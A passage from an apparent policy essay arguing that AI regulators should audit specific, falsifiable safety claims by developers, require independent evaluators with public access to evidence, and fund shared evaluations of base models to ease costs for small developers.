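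Regulators shouldn't demand proof that a model is completely safe, because no test can provide it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a more workable arrangement, in which developers make specific safety claims and outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them. For a class of models, the claim might be that a new member scores no more than 2 points above the tested ones on a named set of hacking tasks, given specified tools and a fixed number of attempts. The evaluators could choose which members to test. Cotra warns that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims of this kind, so there is often nothing definite to audit.

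Evaluators also need to be independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them, and that no payment depend on the findings. Independence doesn't guarantee that the public can check the result. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may justify keeping the evidence from competitors, but a regulator deciding whether to exempt a whole class of models should be able to see it.

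Putting the burden of testing on developers is hardest on small ones, as it was on nanotube producers who couldn't afford a 90-day inhalation study. Hugging Face notes that AI companies, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same evaluations because they publish only the final scores. Regulators could reduce the burden by paying for shared tests of widely used base models and publishing the detailed results. A developer that fine-tunes a well-tested base model would then have to pay only to test its changes.
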